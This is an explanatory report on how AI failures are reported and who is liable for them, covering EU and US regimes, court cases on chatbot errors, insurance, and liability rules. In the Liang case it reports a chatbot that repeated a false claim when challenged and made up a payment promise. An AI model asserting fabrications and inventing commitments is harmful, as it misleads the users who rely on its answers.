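Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file.

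### How organisations respond in practice

Most evidence about what happens after a failure comes from the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, using one media article for each entry. The researchers used a language model to extract the reported responses and could classify 6,893 of the entries.

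Many responses did not fit an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk, so the researchers added four groups: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. These made up between 37% and 42% of all labels, depending on the database. In each database, more than three-quarters of the classified entries included at least one of them. Plans for managing AI risk therefore leave out much of what follows a publicised failure, such as lawsuits, compensation and bans.

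The data can't show which responses work. A newspaper may report a company's promise to fix a model and never check whether it did, and lawsuits are more newsworthy than software updates. Some responses also come from courts and regulators rather than the organisation that failed. But Popchanovska and colleagues make a good argument that a company that denies a failure may prolong the harm as well as protect its reputation, because regulators need to know about a failure before they can act on it.

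Reports under Article 73 should eventually provide better evidence, because they must lead to an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action. But they go to the authorities, so other companies will learn from them only if the authorities publish what they find. In aviation, by contrast, pilots at one airline can learn from a near miss at another.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Approval before use | Change control | Monitoring | Reporting | Power to stop |
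|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider assesses itself for most listed uses | New assessment after a substantial change, unless planned | By the provider, for the system's lifetime | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Overseers can halt it; authorities can order a recall |
| US medical devices | FDA review for most AI devices | New application for significant changes, unless planned | By the manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | FDA can order a recall |
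| US bank models, 2011 approach | Bank's independent validators | Fresh validation after important changes | By the bank, against outcomes | To the bank's managers and board | Bank can restrict or withdraw the model |
| OpenAI's own measures | OpenAI's review at each stage | Review before each wider use | Continual containment tests | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, under EU law | OpenAI, within 35 seconds of an order |

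All four regimes require testing or review, but their largest gap is that none sets a general rule for how many cases a developer must test or how sure it must be that grave errors are rare. A single number would not make sense for every use, but regulators could require each developer to state the highest failure rate consistent with its test results. This would show how weak a safety claim is when it is based on 100 cases.

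The rules also leave a gap for products built on hosted models. The company that sells a medical device or a credit-scoring system has to control changes and monitor results, but the supplier of the language model inside it may be the only one who knows that the model has changed. Requiring suppliers to announce updates and keep old versions available for a few months would help all their customers.

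Not all rules require companies to report near misses. US medical device makers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for high-risk systems, so European authorities may learn of a dangerous error only after it has harmed someone.

These regimes also examine one product or one company at a time, although many organisations may use the same model. Aldridge and Krawciw point to August 2007, when one or more large investment funds sold shares in a hurry and caused losses at other funds with similar strategies. The funds had no formal connection, and each could have passed a review of its own model. Article 72's duty to study interactions with other AI systems partly addresses this, but a provider can't study systems at companies whose data it never sees. Only a regulator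 that collected information from all lenders could find out how many would reject the same applicant because of the same mistake.

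## Who answers for the harm when a model errs?

A regulator can make a company correct a harmful mistake, but the people already harmed usually have to claim compensation themselves. To win, they generally have to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Neither idea fits learned models well, because a company can build a model carefully, test it well and sell it in working order, and still know that it will give some wrong answers.

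### Careless act or defective product

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a dangerously wrong dose once in 100,000 answers, and each error does a patient $50,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is 50 cents an answer. Under one test of carelessness, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. A program that checks doses against a table costs one cent an answer and catches nine errors in ten, preventing 45 cents of harm, so omitting it is careless. Having a pharmacist read every answer would cost $4 and prevent at most the remaining five cents of harm, so the test doesn't require it. One answer in a million will still harm somebody,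 and nobody is to blame for that harm under this test.

American product liability law holds a manufacturer responsible for an item that departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, even if the manufacturer was careful. It also covers products that a reasonable alternative design would have made safer, and missing warnings. For the chatbot, a court would have to decide whether the defect was the wrong answer, the error rate or a missing safeguard.

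If each wrong answer is a defect, the patient only has to show that the answer was wrong and caused the injury. But every clinic gets the same model, so a wrong answer is unlike a crack in a bottle, which makes that bottle different from the others. This reading would also make every language model defective, because they all give some wrong answers.

If the defect is a high error rate, the court needs the chatbot's measured error rate on similar questions and a rate to compare it with, such as that of other chatbots or pharmacists. Even then, as with the wrongly ranked emergency calls, nobody can tell which patients a lower rate would have spared.

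A missing safeguard is the easiest of these for a court to judge, because the court can ask whether a dose check was available, what it would have cost and whether it would have stopped this error. But if no known safeguard would have prevented the injury, the patient gets no compensation.

### Whether the chatbot speaks for the company

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about flights to his grandmother's funeral. According to its reply, travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers do not have to check one part of a website against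 another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

A German court has since rejected a similar argument. Two doctors ran a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held them responsible regardless of what data it used.

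A chatbot's promise does not always bind the company, though. In June 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration, and that there was no evidence that the provider had used the chatbot to make one.

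These results can be reconciled. Moffatt reasonably believed the information on an airline's website about its own fares, and paid more as a result. Liang had no comparable reason to think that a company would pay him 100,000 yuan because its chatbot had made up an offer.

### Providers that took care

Liang also lost his claim for the false information. The Hangzhou court ruled that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. The legal newspaper 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) lists four reasons: such a service has no specific use or workable quality standard, its content is not usually highly dangerous, the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and liability without fault might hold back the industry.

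The court then said that care requires a provider to strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry. This provider had posted warnings and used document search to make answers more accurate, so it was not at fault. Liang had also produced no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes the duty on illegal content as one to achieve a result, and the duty on accuracy as one to make reasonable efforts.

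An American court reached a similar conclusion in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely included an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist suspected an error and confirmed it within 90 minutes. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the Georgia court dismissed the case on three grounds. The court found that a reader who knew of ChatGPT's warnings and past fabrications would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI fell short of reasonable care, and that he had admitted suffering no loss.

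Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would fabricate information. The court answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took". The court's reasoning about negligence is sound, but it leaves open how much care is enough. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry standard a court would judge it by.

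Neither case shows how the law would treat someone who believed a fabrication and came to serious harm. Liang proved no loss, and the journalist didn't believe the output. The Hangzhou court did say that providers must meet higher standards in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

### A summary that no source supported

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", a word Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, answered that the firm was known for dubious practices. The summary linked the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

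A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a sister company, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law normally protects a search engine until someone tells it about an obvious violation, because search is essential to using the internet. The court found that this protection did not apply because the summary had its own wording and structure, contained claims found in none of the linked pages, and was not essential to searching. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since no other website had made those claims.

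Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not excused because readers could disprove it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* cites studies in which barely 1% of users clicked on a source.

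Four days later, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI summaries about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court saw the summaries as information from other websites, not as the search company's own commercial statements. The legal claims differed, but the two courts disagree about whose words a summary contains. Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, and Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

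The Munich and Hangzhou courts also drew opposite conclusions about control. The Munich court held Google responsible for the summary because only Google could influence the system, while the Hangzhou court treated the provider's limited control over each answer as a reason for leniency. Both descriptions are accurate, because a developer can greatly change how often a model fabricates but can't choose which answers will be wrong.

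The remedies also differ. The Munich publishers wanted an order to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault, while Liang and Walters wanted money. An order to stop works fairly well against false statements, because a filter can block a known falsehood about a named firm without retraining the model, but the order does not protect other firms from false statements.

### After a complaint

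Once someone complains, the company knows about an error that nobody could have predicted. The Munich publishers complained on 2 February. Google sent them to an online form and, three weeks later, asked for more information. By then, a similar summary had appeared again. The court thought that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but should then cover more than obvious violations, since Google could compare the summary with its sources.

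Prior notice also matters in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between August and October 2025, including invented rape accusations and an invented criminal record. Because he is a public figure, he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He alleges that he had been complaining publicly since 2023 and that Google's legal department received two letters before the first of the 22 statements.

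In July 2026, the judge let the case continue. She did not decide whether Google was liable, since Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could conceivably succeed. She distinguished *Walters*, which the Georgia court decided after both sides had produced evidence, and left the effect of Google's warnings for later. Starbuck also claimed, based on the chatbot's own answers, that Google had deliberately biased it against him and that it had told falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge declined to rule this out. Those answers are poor evidence, since the same system had allegedly invented everything else about him. The letters are a better basis for the case, if they identified the false statements.

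In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai asks whether a company in such cases must eliminate fabrications to avoid liability, or only make reasonable efforts to reduce them. So far, the courts that awarded or considered damages have generally asked whether the company took reasonable care. A company that ignores specific complaints will find it hard to show that it did.

### Europe's new product rules

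The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if nobody proves they were careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems that run on the supplier's computers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

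The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, and lost money or a damaged reputation alone is not enough. It therefore would not have helped Moffatt, Liang or the publishers, and it would not help the nurse whose card the bank blocked.

The Directive may not cover harm from a wrong dose given by a chatbot, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product after it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts could treat a chatbot like the newspaper, or as software that fails at its function. The second view seems better for a program sold to calculate doses, but courts have not yet decided.

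A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains responsible while it controls the product, for instance by supplying updates. If a hosted model becomes dangerous because of an update, or because the supplier failed to provide one needed for safety, the supplier can't avoid liability by showing that the first version was safe. Failure to provide a needed update could cover some cases of drift. A better later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

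The Directive also helps with the gap between product makers and model suppliers. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, perhaps by retraining it, counts as a manufacturer itself.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but with more help than before. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Breaches of the AI Act's duties for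 high-risk systems will not help claimants until those duties begin in 2027 and 2028.

### Errors known in kind but not in instance

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. What the company knew is irrelevant. This defence seems at first to suit learned models well, because often no feasible test would have found the particular error.

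The old Directive had a similar defence, and courts considered it in cases where people knew of a danger but could not identify the dangerous item. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to show which bags did. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled similarly in 1995, over a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a crack inspection had missed. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for HIV-infected blood that the available test could not detect.

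If courts follow the English and German decisions, the defence will not cover fabrication, because every developer knows that language models fabricate, even though none can list the false answers in advance. The defence could still protect a developer from liability for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. For a hosted model, that protection would end once researchers published the problem, because the supplier still controls the product.

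A developer may do better to argue that there was no defect. The English judge held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood partly because nobody had told the public about the infected bags. Chatbot users, by contrast, see a warning on nearly every screen. If a warning lowers the safety that people are entitled to expect, a company could use one to escape liability even where the defence would fail. Courts should be reluctant to allow this where a product is useful only if people rely on its answers, which was the Munich court's point about search summaries.

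### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Professionals who rely on a model's output often have to answer for it themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for submitting a brief with non-existent cases from ChatGPT and standing by those cases after the court questioned them. In June 2025, the English High Court considered two such matters together. In one, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and warned that penalties could range from public criticism to contempt proceedings.

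By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI. The count can't show whether penalties deter lawyers, because the number of lawyers using AI has also grown. It also leaves out fabrications that no judge or opponent noticed.

These courts punish the failure to check, so they don't need to decide what error rate is acceptable. That is fair when checking is quick. At two minutes each, looking up 45 citations takes an hour and a half. Finding out whether a real case supports the lawyer's point takes much longer. And a patient who asks about a dose may have no practical way to check the answer, so the same rule would leave the patient to bear the loss.

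### Why insurers hesitate

Insurance works by pooling independent risks. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI models, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, or $10,000 a customer. If the losses are independent, it will pay no more than $21 million in about 999 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and one error affects them all. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it consists of a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. To be able to pay, the insurer must have far more capital available, and investors want a return on it. At 8% a year, this changes the price roughly as follows:

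| | Independent losses | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per customer | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | $11 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of capital per customer | $880 | $79,200 |
| Premium before other costs | $10,880 | $89,200 |

Few customers would pay $89,200 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. Insuring users of different models would help, but less than it appears to, because different models make many of the same errors.

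Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In July 2026, a headline alongside Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that insurers' interest in such exclusions was growing.

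Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a model performs worse than it did when first assessed. If a chatbot's answers were 95% correct at that assessment and later only 85% correct, the policy could cover the resulting claims.

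The two responses are consistent. An insurer can price the risk that a model will perform below a measured level, because it can test the model and limit what it pays. It can't easily price a rare error that harms thousands of customers at once, since there is little past data and the losses don't average out. The exclusions therefore show that a law requiring every developer to carry unlimited insurance would probably fail because too few insurers would sell it, not that AI is too dangerous to insure. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined mandatory insurance with a limit on total liability.

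### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a chatbot earns $500,000 per million answers, and those answers cause 100 injuries that cost $10,000 each. A safeguard would cost $200,000 and reduce the injuries to 40.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
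|---|---|---|
| Profit before compensation | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Harm to users | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer's result under negligence | −$500,000 | +$300,000 |
| Developer's result under strict liability | −$500,000 | −$100,000 |

Both rules make the safeguard worthwhile. But under negligence the developer releases the chatbot and injured users bear $400,000 of harm, while under strict liability the developer doesn't release it. If the chatbot's only benefit is the developer's profit, not releasing it is the right result, because the harm exceeds the profit by $100,000. If users also gain $300,000 more than they pay, strict liability keeps a useful product off the market.

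Strict liability gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would never notice were missing. A claimant can point to a missing dose check but would struggle to identify a better training method that the developer chose not to try. Under negligence, a developer who leaves out such an improvement will probably pay no damages, and one who follows common industry practice is fairly safe from liability even if the practice is poor.

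Liability rules also affect what companies record and disclose. Under negligence, a file of known errors is evidence that the company should have acted, which gives it a reason not to look for errors. Strict liability weakens that reason because the company pays whether or not it knew, though its records can still help a claimant prove what caused an injury. Negligence also encourages companies to publish warnings. These inform users, but users can't tell from a general warning on every answer which answers to check.

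The best argument for negligence is that it treats models like the people they replace. Suppose doctors performing some task injure 1,000 patients, 300 of them through carelessness, and a model would injure 500. Under negligence, the doctors pay for 300 injuries, while under strict liability the model's developer pays for 500, although the model is much safer. A hospital might keep the doctors because their mistakes cost it less. Xiao Wan, a judge of the Hangzhou court, also worries that strict liability early in a technology's development would slow innovation. The Georgia court went further and suggested that OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT if it were liable for every error. That seems exaggerated, because most false answers cause no loss that anyone could claim for.

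Some rules fall between negligence and strict liability. *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (Zhu, 2026) proposes presuming fault when a company that processes personal data generates false information about someone, so the company would have to prove it took care. This would suit cases like Starbuck's, where the evidence is in the company's files. For false statements, a duty of care that becomes much stricter after a complaint seems reasonable, because the company can then check one specific claim. The case for strict liability is stronger for physical injuries, because the developer can inspect the model and spread the loss by adding its cost to the price of every answer, while an injured patient can do neither.
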